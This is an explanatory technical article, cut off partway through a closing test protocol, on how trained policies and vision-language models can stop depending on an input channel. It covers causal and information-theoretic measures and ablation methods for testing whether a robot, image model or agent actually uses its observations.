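# Policies that stop using their observations under optimization pressure

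## Policies, observations and the cost of ignoring one

A machine-learning system can score well at its task even after its actions have stopped depending on evidence that should change them. The system appears to work well while conditions resemble those of training, because the usual action is then nearly always right. The fault shows when the evidence favors a different action and the system takes the usual one anyway.

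A warehouse robot might carry boxes down an aisle and have to halt when a warning lamp overhead lights up. The robot also has a clock, wheel sensors and a radio link for instructions. Each of these separable sources of input, including the lamp, is a *channel*. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of numerical settings that nobody chose by hand.

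In reinforcement learning, engineers train a policy by letting the robot act, scoring what happens with a number called the reward, and adjusting the network so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. The lamp is not part of that sum, so it affects training only to the extent that halting for it brings reward. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how long training pushes the policy towards a higher score on a fixed objective and a fixed set of tasks. More pressure produces a policy better suited to those tasks, and whether that policy reads the lamp depends on the tasks.

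Researchers in several fields have described versions of this failure under different names. The sections below begin with tests that show whether a system uses an input. They then compare habits, policies whose own regularity makes a signal redundant, shortcut learning (relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer) and sycophancy (fitting answers to what the user wants), and describe experiments from 2025 and 2026 on robots, image models and language agents. They end with a 2026 case in which language models acted against evidence available to them, and with the dispute over whether such behaviour is a failure of alignment or of ability.

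### Open-loop and closed-loop control

Control engineers have long distinguished between closed-loop controllers, which adjust their actions as observations come in, and open-loop controllers, which do not. A washing machine on a timer is open-loop because it runs the same programme whatever the state of the clothes.

Let H be the history of everything the policy has done and observed up to time t, and let π_t(H) be the action it then takes. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy open-loop if π_t(H) = π_t(H′) for every time t and every pair of histories H and H′, which means the whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. Other definitions let the policy use what it observes at the start. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen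 and colleagues, 2018) counts a robot policy as open-loop if it acts on its initial input alone. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as calling tools. An open-loop agent plans all its tool calls from the opening request and never revises the plan in response to what the tools return. Under all three definitions, observations that arrive along the way don't change what the policy does, and that is what *open-loop behaviour* means here.

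A machine can be open-loop in one respect and closed-loop in another. Osa and colleagues describe an autonomous helicopter that flies acrobatic manoeuvres. The system sets the desired path beforehand and does not update it in flight, while a lower-level controller continuously corrects the helicopter's motion using its observed state. Similarly, the warehouse robot might use its wheel sensors to steer expertly and recover from every bump, yet still drive on when the lamp is lit. Anyone watching would think it was responsive. It is therefore better to ask whether a policy is open-loop *with respect to a given channel*.

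Open-loop control is not always a mistake. In the standard textbook problem (linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise, and sensors whose accuracy does not depend on the controller's actions), Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that the advantage of feedback over the best fixed plan grows in proportion to the length of the run. They then study one-dimensional systems in which the quality of an observation depends on the action. When the available information is weak enough in these systems, the total advantage of any policy over the best fixed plan stays bounded, even over an endless run.

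When information is neither weak nor strong, a controller that treats its best estimate of the state as the truth gains only a bounded amount from its observations. When its estimate is near zero, it takes a small action, which produces a weak observation and hardly improves the estimate. A policy that occasionally takes a larger action than its estimate calls for, just to get a better reading, gains an advantage that keeps growing. A channel can therefore appear worthless if the policy using it never acts to make it informative.

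### Unregistered, unused or misread

Suppose the lamp lights and the robot drives on. That leaves at least three explanations.

The signal may be *unregistered*, perhaps because the lamp hangs outside the camera's frame or because the network compresses the image so heavily that lit and dark lamps come out the same. It may be *registered but unused*, meaning that lit and dark lamps produce different activity inside the network but the same motor commands. Or it may be *misread*. For example, the network may respond to the lit lamp as it would to a sign that the loading bay is free, so the robot speeds up.

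Research on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, makes much the same division. The protocol in *See, Think, Use* (2026) traces a wrong answer to a failure to see, a failure to reason, or a failure to use what the model saw. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) has only two categories, but defines them more strictly. Let e(I) be the evidence that a model extracts from an image I. A perceptual failure occurs when e(I) lacks the fact that determines the correct decision. A process failure occurs when e(I) contains that fact but the model's answer differs from the one that correct reasoning from e(I) would give. Process failure therefore covers both a robot that sees a red lamp but doesn't use it and one that sees the lamp but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The two should be kept apart here, because a robot that speeds up at a red lamp is plainly responding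 to it.

A better camera helps when a policy fails to register a signal, but not when it registers the signal and doesn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined how common each failure is, for example when the traffic light in a picture is red and the model answers "green". They trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier that tries to recover a fact from a model's internal activity, and applied it to errors about colour, material and shape on more than 6,000 images. They estimate that the needed evidence was present inside the model in 84.4% of errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both open models of modest size.

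A probe can guess from an incidental cue or miss evidence that is there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived bounds by checking how the probe behaves when the relevant object is more or less conspicuous, and even their conservative lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. They also found that pushing the models' attention towards the relevant object corrected errors at twice the rate where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none, as one would expect if the probe detects something the model could have used.

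The problem is starker in robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They left the scene unchanged but rewrote the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13.0%. On physical robots, the two policies tested went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. Yet simple probes could recover the newly named object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy. This failure didn't show up in ordinary success rates because in ordinary tests the scene alone is enough to tell which object to pick up.

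When a probe finds a signal in a policy that performs badly, the policy may still be using that signal, and it takes an intervention to show otherwise. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports on agents that had to track a hidden state to earn reward. In nine tasks the agents fell visibly short in similar ways, but probe scores for the hidden state ranged from 0.03, about chance, to 0.65, so behaviour alone could not distinguish a missing signal from a recoverable one. On one of the tasks where the state was recoverable, the experimenters also edited it inside the network. In three of five training runs, the edit changed the agent's action more often than a random edit of the same size did; in the other two, it made no more difference than the random edit. Some of those agents were therefore using the state even though they performed badly.

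### Input dependence

The *input dependence* of a policy on a channel is how much its output changes when that channel changes and all else stays fixed. It describes what would happen if someone intervened to change the lamp. Confusing this with a correlation between lamp and action is an easy and harmful mistake.

Suppose that in the warehouse where the robot learned its job, a cleaning crew works the aisle every day at three o'clock, and the lamp lights only then. A robot that halts whenever the lamp is lit and a robot that ignores the lamp and halts whenever the clock shows three will both halt at three. Their logs will be identical, and in both the lamp will predict halting perfectly. If somebody spills oil at eleven one morning and the lamp lights, only the robot that uses the lamp will stop.

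In fact at least four rules fit the training log, and it takes more than one intervention to tell them apart:

| Rule the robot follows | Lamp lit at three (training) | Lamp lit at eleven | Lamp dark at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt if the lamp is lit | halts | halts | drives |
| Halt if it is three o'clock | halts | drives | halts |
| Halt if either holds | halts | halts | halts |
| Halt only if both hold | halts | drives | drives |

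Statisticians use different notation for observing that the lamp is lit and for lighting it. P(halt | lamp lit) is the share of logged moments with the lamp lit at which the robot halted. P(halt | do(lamp lit)) is the probability that the robot halts when someone lights the lamp by hand, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether it was lit. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that the two agree only where the link between lamp and action comes from the lamp's direct influence, with no common cause behind both. For the robot that goes by the clock, the hour of the day is a common cause, since it determines both when the lamp lights and when the robot halts.

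*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same notation to define when a policy responds to a variable. A policy *responds* to X if, in some setting of the background circumstances, some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision. Testing in only one setting can therefore miss a response. The robot that halts only if both conditions hold does respond to the lamp, but a tester who tried the lamp only at eleven would not see it.

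Everything else is held fixed when measuring an input's influence because averaging over the other inputs can hide it. Suppose two lamps are each lit half the time, independently of each other, and a robot halts when exactly one of them is lit. Lighting the left lamp leaves the average rate of halting at one half, so by that measure the lamp has no influence. But if the right lamp is held either on or off, the left lamp determines whether the robot halts. Janzing and colleagues use this pattern to rule out the average effect as a general measure of causal strength.

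How the instruction is changed also matters. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, on the object-handling tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the instruction clearly affects the policy. But naming a different object on the same tasks seldom redirected the robot. A policy can depend on whether its instruction looks normal while hardly depending on what the instruction asks for, so a claim about input dependence should specify how the input was changed.

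### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory offers a measure that anyone can compute from a log. The *mutual information* between a channel X and an action Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. In words, it is how much, on average, learning the state of the lamp reduces one's uncertainty about the action. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The value is zero exactly when lamp and action are statistically independent. If the lamp is lit on half of all runs and the robot always obeys it, the mutual information is one bit.

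If the lamp lights less often, the mutual information falls even though the same robot still obeys it. The mutual information is about 0.29 bits when the lamp is lit on 5% of runs and about 0.011 bits when it is lit on 0.1%. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as measuring the factual influence of one variable on another, under the inputs that actually occur. The potential influence is the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce, which for this robot is one bit however often the lamp lights. A low value computed from a log may therefore mean that the policy neglects the lamp, or only that the lamp was rarely lit.

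The clock causes worse trouble. The clock-driven robot shows as much mutual information between lamp and action as the lamp-driven one, though the lamp does nothing to it. The natural repair is to ask what the lamp adds for someone who already knows the time. *Conditional mutual information* given a third variable Z does this:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(x,y,z) log [ P(x,y|z) / (P(x|z) P(y|z)) ]

In the training log, the conditional mutual information between the lamp and the action, given the time, is zero for both robots. That seems right for the clock-driven robot, but not for the one that obeys the lamp. The time already determines whether the lamp is lit, so the lamp adds no information about the action. Janzing and colleagues make the general point that if X is a copy of Z, then I(X;Y|Z) must be 0, even when X influences Y strongly. No other formula applied to the log could distinguish the robots,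 because both produced the same log. Distinguishing them requires changing when the lamp is lit, for example by lighting it at eleven. If a tester lights it at random times and then computes the mutual information, the result does measure influence.

Measures computed from logs can still serve as alarms. *Tri-Info* (2026) describes a failure predictor for robots that computes entropy (the variety of actions or states) and mutual information over a sliding window of recent behaviour. One failure it describes is the phantom grasp, in which the robot keeps moving although its observations no longer drive its actions. Such a monitor can run while the robot works, without anyone interfering with the robot's inputs, but it would not have flagged the clock-driven robot before the oil spill.

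### What the lamp is worth

To show that a robot *should* depend on the lamp, we need the *value of information*, which is the best expected reward attainable with an observation minus the best attainable without it. Everitt and colleagues, who trace the idea to Howard in 1966, call an observation *material* if removing it lowers the best attainable expected utility. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that an extra observation never lowers the maximal expected utility, so the value can't be negative, at least when observing is free. This is because a policy can always ignore an observation that doesn't help.

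Suppose continuing earns 1 if the aisle is safe and loses 10 if it is unsafe, while stopping earns 0 either way. Let p be the probability that the aisle is safe, and suppose the lamp is perfect, so it is lit exactly when the aisle is unsafe.

Without the lamp, the robot has to do the same thing every time. Always continuing earns p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is 11p − 10. At p = 0.95 that is 0.45, better than the 0 it would earn by always stopping. With the lamp, the robot continues when it is safe and stops otherwise, which earns p on average, or 0.95. The lamp is therefore worth 0.50 per run, more than the robot could earn without it. At p = 0.999, always continuing earns 0.989 and following the lamp earns 0.999, so the same perfect lamp is worth 0.010 per run.

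| Share of runs that are safe | Best expected reward without the lamp | Best expected reward with it | Value of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 (always stop) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.45 (always continue) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.89 (always continue) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 0.989 (always continue) | 0.999 | 0.010 |

When p exceeds 10/11, continuing is the better choice without the lamp, and the lamp is worth 10(1 − p), the average damage it prevents. This value falls as p rises because accidents become rarer, though each one is just as bad.

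A real lamp also gives false alarms. Suppose it lights in every unsafe case and in 5% of safe ones. At p = 0.95, obeying it is still better than ignoring it, since the robot avoids 0.50 of expected damage and loses less than 0.05 to needless stops. At p = 0.999, the robot still loses about 0.05 to needless stops but avoids only 0.010 of expected damage, so the policy with the highest expected reward is to ignore the lamp. Training that rewards the robot correctly will then push it towards ignoring the lamp.

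The value of a channel depends on which other channels the policy has. In the warehouse with the three o'clock cleaning crew, a robot that can observe either the lamp or the clock gains nothing from observing the other. Designers also want some neglect. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades, where an applicant's high school bears on the grade and gender does not. An optimal predictor then needs to respond to the school but has no reason to respond to gender. This is *efficient neglect*, in which a policy does not depend on a channel and would gain nothing worth having by depending on it.

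### When neglect is a fault

Suppose the robot is trained where 99.9% of runs are safe, and it learns to always continue. It earns 0.989 out of a possible 0.999, or 99% of the attainable reward, and few engineers would investigate the missing 1%. In a busier warehouse where 95% of runs are safe, the same policy earns 0.45 out of a possible 0.95, which is less than half the attainable reward.

More training of the same kind is a weak remedy. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy after each batch of runs. If a batch holds 32 runs and the lamp lights in one run in a thousand, only about 3% of batches contain a lit lamp, compared with about 81% if it lights in one run in twenty. Even then, the policy must happen to halt while the lamp is lit to learn that halting earns more reward.

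*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) tests whether this occurs outside arithmetic, in agents trained on a small task. A signal at the start sets one of two modes, and after some distracting steps the agent must choose the action that fits the mode, with the signal no longer visible. Galozy measures dependence on the signal as the distance between the agent's final action probabilities in the two modes, from 0 (the signal makes no difference) to 2 (it fully determines the action). The agents trained on an even mix of modes until this distance passed 1.90, then on a lopsided mix. The distance ended at 1.94 when one mode made up 60% of cases, 1.85 at 90%, 1.74 at 95% and 1.37 at 98%. At 98%, reward on the lopsided mix stayed near its best, but performance fell on the reversed mix, where the rare mode became the common one. Networks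 with four times as many hidden units did no better.

These results are averages over ten training runs of a toy problem, and the dependence is only partly lost even at the most lopsided mix. Between the two stages of training, Galozy also reduced the reward for the correct final choice. But that reduction applied at every mix, and the dependence survived at 60%, so the lopsided mix is the more likely cause of the decline.

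Galozy also proves a lower bound on this loss. Suppose two situations call for different actions, and a policy's probability of taking any given action differs by at most ε between them. Its probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations then sum to at most 1 + ε, so in at least one of them it acts correctly with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. If a wrong action lowers the reward by at least Δ, the policy's expected reward under the worst mix of situations is at least (Δ/2)(1 − ε) below the maximum. A policy that ignores the signal has ε = 0, so it loses at least Δ/2 under that mix, but it loses almost nothing when the situation that needs the signal almost never arises.

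Whether ignoring an observation is a fault therefore depends on the situations in which the policy will act. Input dependence is a property of the policy, so an engineer can measure it without knowing where the robot will work, but the value of information depends on the task and changes with the warehouse. An engineer who finds that the lamp has no effect on the robot must still estimate how often the aisle will be unsafe in the robot's warehouse to judge whether that is a fault.

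## How to test whether an input is being used

To find out whether the warehouse robot uses the lamp, an engineer has to change the lamp and see what the robot does. This is called a *channel ablation*. The tester removes, blanks, shuffles, swaps or edits one channel, keeps everything else the same, and measures the effect on the output. For a language agent, the channel might be a tool result or a passage in the transcript of its earlier actions.

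These changes test different things. Removing the input is the easiest to run, but people often conclude more from it than it can show. The table lists the changes from crudest to most exact.

| Change to the channel | If the output changes | If the output stays the same | Null edit to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The policy needed its content, or reacts to its absence | The other channels suffice for this output | None exists, so compare with repeated runs |
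| Blank it (black image, noise, empty text) | As for removal, or the policy reacts to an input unlike its training data | As for removal | A second, different kind of blank |
| Shuffle it among cases | The output depends on something in the channel | Unclear, since some cases receive an input that calls for the same output | The cases that received such an input |
| Swap in an input that calls for a different output | The output depends on the relevant content, if the null edit changes it less | The policy does not use the evidence in this case | An input from another case that calls for the same output |
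| Edit one decisive fact | The output depends on that fact | The policy neglects the fact or fails to register it | A similar edit to an irrelevant detail |
| Withdraw the evidence | The output rested on that evidence | The policy can reach the output by another route | Reordering or renaming that keeps the evidence intact |
| Reverse the evidence | The policy follows the evidence, if it moves to the output now supported | Something outweighs the evidence, or the policy missed it | The same reordering or renaming |

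### Repeated runs and null edits

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an edit changes 12% of a model's answers, but rerunning the model on the unedited input changes 11%, the edit did almost nothing. A policy may also react to the editing itself, for example to a visible patch in a photograph. A *null edit* tests for this by altering the channel without changing the correct output.

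*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) used both controls. Its experiments replaced the values a model had computed and stored from one image with values from another. When the replacements came from the same image, the model produced identical text in all 59 cases, so the replacement itself did no damage. In another control, the second image differed only in the colour of an object irrelevant to the question. The experimenters also had the model continue an answer from its own opening words, with nothing replaced. The wording matched the original in only 142 of 189 cases, but the final answer matched in 185, so final answers are safer to compare.

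A test that compares only final answers can miss a partial effect. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that altering the relevant object often weakened a model's internal support for the right answer without changing its top-ranked answer. Testers with access to the model's probabilities should record them too.

### What removal shows

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of the time the questions of six image and video benchmarks, first with the images and then without them. They define the *mirage score* as

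mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images

Without the pictures, the models averaged between 70% and 80%. Results on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones near the top. The models rarely objected that the pictures were missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that were not attached, every model tested described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average.

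A high mirage score mainly reflects how well the questions can be answered without their images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model could only read text, the text of the questions must have been enough to achieve these scores.

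A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. The robot that halts for either the lamp or the clock uses the lamp, even though it will still halt at three when someone covers the lamp. Asadi and colleagues agree, writing that they "do not claim that models never use images".

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore an input when they can often get the right answer without it. Their models had to decide whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). A model trained on hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy on a standard dataset, against 91% for a model trained on both sentences. Many researchers had taken results like the 70% as grounds to dismiss models trained on both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger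 picked 600 examples, from this task and a related one, that a simple model could solve from word patterns or without the context, which in the first task is the premise. They then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. The full model got more than 70% right for every kind of rewriting except one, where it got 42%, so it was mostly using the context even though it could have ignored it.

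That result doesn't hold for every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the experiment on more tasks and datasets, and found that some models trained on the full input rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data.

A large drop in accuracy when the input is removed is more informative. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. The text couldn't have supplied most of those correct answers, so the image did. The tester still has to check that the models tried to answer without the image, because a model that declines scores zero even if it could have worked out some answers from the text.

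The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of test. The models in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) averaged over 95% on questions about ordinary pictures without seeing them, but they did much worse on questions about pictures with counterintuitive content. *GroundBench* (2026) describes an extreme case, a set of objects for which the most common answer is always right. Removing the image for these objects cannot distinguish a model that uses it from one that always gives the most common answer.

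Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, that deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in one benchmark, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The questions have at most five options, so random guessing should score at least 20%. The below-chance score suggests that the filter also removes questions the models guessed correctly by luck, and so keeps those on which their most likely guess is wrong. The filtered scores can rank the compared models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they probably understate how well those models interpret images.

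### Correcting for chance

The mirage score has another defect, which is that it gives credit for guessing. On a two-option test, a model that scores 60% with the image and 50% without it has a mirage score of 83%, although without the image it does no better than a coin. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level c from both accuracies:

blind retention = (accuracy without image − c) ÷ (accuracy with image − c)

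Suppose a model scores 0.75 with images and 0.50 without them on a four-option test, where chance is 0.25. The raw ratio of the two scores is 0.67. Blind retention is (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.50, so the model keeps half of its above-chance score without the images.

Ye and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. BLINK tests visual perception and MathVerse sets mathematics problems with diagrams. Their raw ratios are almost equal, but the corrected ones are far apart:

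| Multiple-choice benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The correction is unreliable when a model barely beats chance with the image, because the denominator is then close to zero. One model beat chance by 0.026 on a set of questions, and its blind retention was −2.4, with a 95% interval from −18 to 6.5. Retention also depends on the chance level, which is partly a judgement. On HallusionBench, a yes-or-no benchmark, retention is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to one half. Even a reliable figure measures only how well the model can do using the other channels.

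### Shuffling and swapping

Shuffling randomly reassigns the images among the questions, so each image is still natural but no longer belongs to its question. However, many of the new images support the old answer. If half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that reads every image perfectly will still give the same answer about half the time after a shuffle. It is better to choose each replacement image so that the correct answer changes.

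The replacement should also be of the same kind as the original. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on each question with its own image, with an unrelated image of the same kind, with an image of a different kind, and with a black image. Given an ordinary prompt, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions whose image was unrelated or black. Mismatches of the same kind were the hardest to detect because nothing about the image looks wrong. This helps a tester because such a swap gives the model little to react to except the change in evidence.

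Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, built an audit around two swaps. They asked yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays, and then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In the null edit, the new patient had the same answer for that finding. In the test itself, the new patient had the opposite answer. The figures below are shares of the answers that were correct on the original X-ray:

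| System | Changed when the answer should stay | Changed when the answer should flip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| Four systems that use the image | 18% to 26% | 48% to 60% | 23 to 42 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral reacts to a new image about as often when the finding is the same as when it differs, but a tester who ran only the opposite-answer swap would have credited it with some use of the X-ray. The four systems in the last row (one of them a classifier that receives no text) do follow the finding, yet they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them.

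Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is using an input. A language model that received only the question scored 55.3% overall, above both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions where every finding was present, and where always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

### Editing one decisive fact

A test can change one object in an image instead of replacing the whole image. *Seeing without Looking* replaced the object each question was about with a different object, so the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. But a correct answer on the edited image alone is weak evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that always answers "no" would also pass.

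The solution is to score both versions together. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly:

PairAcc = (1/N) Σ C_a C_b

The sum runs over N pairs, and C_a and C_b are 1 if the model answers correctly on the first and second member of the pair, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues, who use the measure to study what training teaches a model about images, give an example in which the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot of labelled points. That point is at (−1, −1) in one version and (6, −1) in the other, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6 while the question stays the same.

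A deterministic policy that ignores the image scores exactly zero. It receives the same question both times, so it gives the same answer. No answer is right for both members, so at least one of C_a and C_b is 0, which makes their product 0 for every pair and the average 0 as well. Its ordinary accuracy on the same pairs could be as high as 50%. A policy that ignores the image and answers at random can score above zero. If it gives the first right answer with probability p and the second with probability q, it gets both right with probability pq, which is at most 1/4 because p + q cannot exceed 1.

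On 600 such pairs about named points, two untrained Qwen models scored 0.455 and 0.768 with the images and exactly 0 without them. When Ye and colleagues removed the images, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions but scored 0 on the pairs.

A positive score from a deterministic model therefore proves that the image affects the answers, but a model that uses the image can still score zero by misreading both plots. The tester can distinguish it from a model that ignores the image by checking whether the two answers in a pair ever differ.

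### Withdrawing and reversing evidence

An agent that analyses data files has more ways to reach an answer than a model looking at one picture. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave such agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they prepared three altered versions of the data. In the null version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers. In the withdrawal version, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In the reversed version, they moved the gene's activity to another cell type, so the data supported a different answer. They confirmed every edit by recomputing a statistic they had chosen in advance.

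Null edits left the answer unchanged in 98% of cases, as did rerunning the agent, so the larger changes under the other edits were real effects. Agents running Claude models answered correctly 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal, the figure fell to 41%.

Using both edits helps show where the remaining answers came from. About a fifth of the correct answers survived withdrawal but changed to match the reversed data. The model could have reached these by elimination, since deleting the evidence for one option leaves the evidence against the others. A similar share survived both edits, as one would expect if the model already knew the answer. Keeping an answer despite reversed data can be reasonable, since a biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts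 established knowledge, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict.

### Tests inside the network

Probes, the small classifiers that recover facts from a model's internal activity, can also look for signs that an answer doesn't depend on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it replied without the image that it couldn't tell. They then trained probes on the model's activity while the image was present. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received opposite labels. On radiology questions, simple probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for another, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier given only the text of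 the answers.

The labels are open to Srikanth and Rudinger's objection that a model may give the same answer with and without the image and still have used the image when it was there. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their finding correlational and leave it to later interventions to test whether this activity affects the answer.

Attention weights are no better as evidence that a model is using an input. They set how strongly each piece of the input feeds into later computation, but *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that many pieces of the image with high attention weights did not matter for the flow of information to the text.

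In *attention knockout*, the tester sets chosen attention weights to zero, for instance every weight from the image to the words of the answer, and checks whether the answer changes. *VLA-Trace* (2026) does this to robot models. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that knockout measures the damage from cutting a path, and a network may not normally use that path. Knockout is a form of removal inside the network, so it has the same limits as removing an input.

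*Activation patching* corresponds to a swap. The tester runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the activity at one place from one run into the other, and measures how the output moves. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied it to two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on recorded demonstrations of simulated tasks. They edited the written instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object absent from the scene, and no text at all. For each layer ℓ they computed

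effect of layer ℓ = error with layer ℓ restored − error of the edited run

where "restored" means that the layer's activity comes from the run with the original instruction, and the error is the gap between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer, so they first estimated the effects with *attribution patching*, which multiplies the difference in activity by the slope of the error. The estimates tracked exact patching closely in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09), so the layer-by-layer estimates for π0.5 deserve little trust.

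GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, but little to an instruction that named an absent object. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A separate comparison of π0.5's overall internal activity also showed visible changes only for the empty instruction and reversed directions.

A tester who tried only the empty instruction would overestimate how much the object's name matters to either robot. When an instruction names an absent object, no response is correct, so a weak reaction alone is ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues' experiments remove that ambiguity for π0.5, which seldom followed a new name even when the object was within reach. Wulff and Cangelosi measured error against the original demonstration, so their results show that words influence the robots' movement but don't show that the robots interpret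 the words correctly.

### How the tests mislead

Replacing an input with an unnatural blank can make image models, too, seem to use it more than they do. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that blacking out parts of a picture pushes a classifier towards unrelated classes and makes it worse at using what remains. In the X-ray audit, some models used the image and also took in text. When the X-ray was replaced with pure noise or a photograph of a cat, these models said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. They kept only 25% to 41% of their correct answers, fewer than under the opposite-answer swap. The text-free classifier in the same audit answered "yes" to 84% of the cat photographs. These results show each system's default answer but little about how it reads an X-ray.

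*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews the usual remedies. Filling the masked region with realistic content can introduce new artefacts, and retraining the model on masked inputs takes a lot of compute and requires access to the model. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the tester can drop the masked patches instead of painting them black, which takes less compute than retraining.

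Redundant channels cause the opposite error. If the lamp and the clock agree, covering either one may change nothing, even though the robot uses both. The tester has to disable them together or make them disagree. For Zhang and Li's agents, the redundant channel was knowledge from training. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely moved. The agents also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had been able to read the data all along.

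A model may also recognize the test. Gemma-4-26B answered most of the cat photographs in the X-ray audit with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". In *Seeing without Looking*, two models that could answer "unknown" did so for about 80% of heavily noisy images but never when the image was missing, so the two tests gave opposite impressions of the same models. The prompt's wording also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on questions without images when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, and that Gemini-3-Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark. During Zhang and Li's preparations, one agent discovered an edit because a compressed file still contained an old file name, so Zhang and Li rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

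### A protocol

A reader with access to a system's inputs and outputs can run the following test without looking inside the network.

1. Name the channel, the fact in it that should matter, and the output that each value of the fact calls for. Decide in advance how large a difference will count as use.
2. Collect at least 100 cases, including many in which the fact goes against the usual output.
3. Run every unedited case twice and record how often the output changes.
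4. Apply a null edit to every case. If it changes the output more often than a repeated run does, make the edit less conspicuous or use natural replacements.
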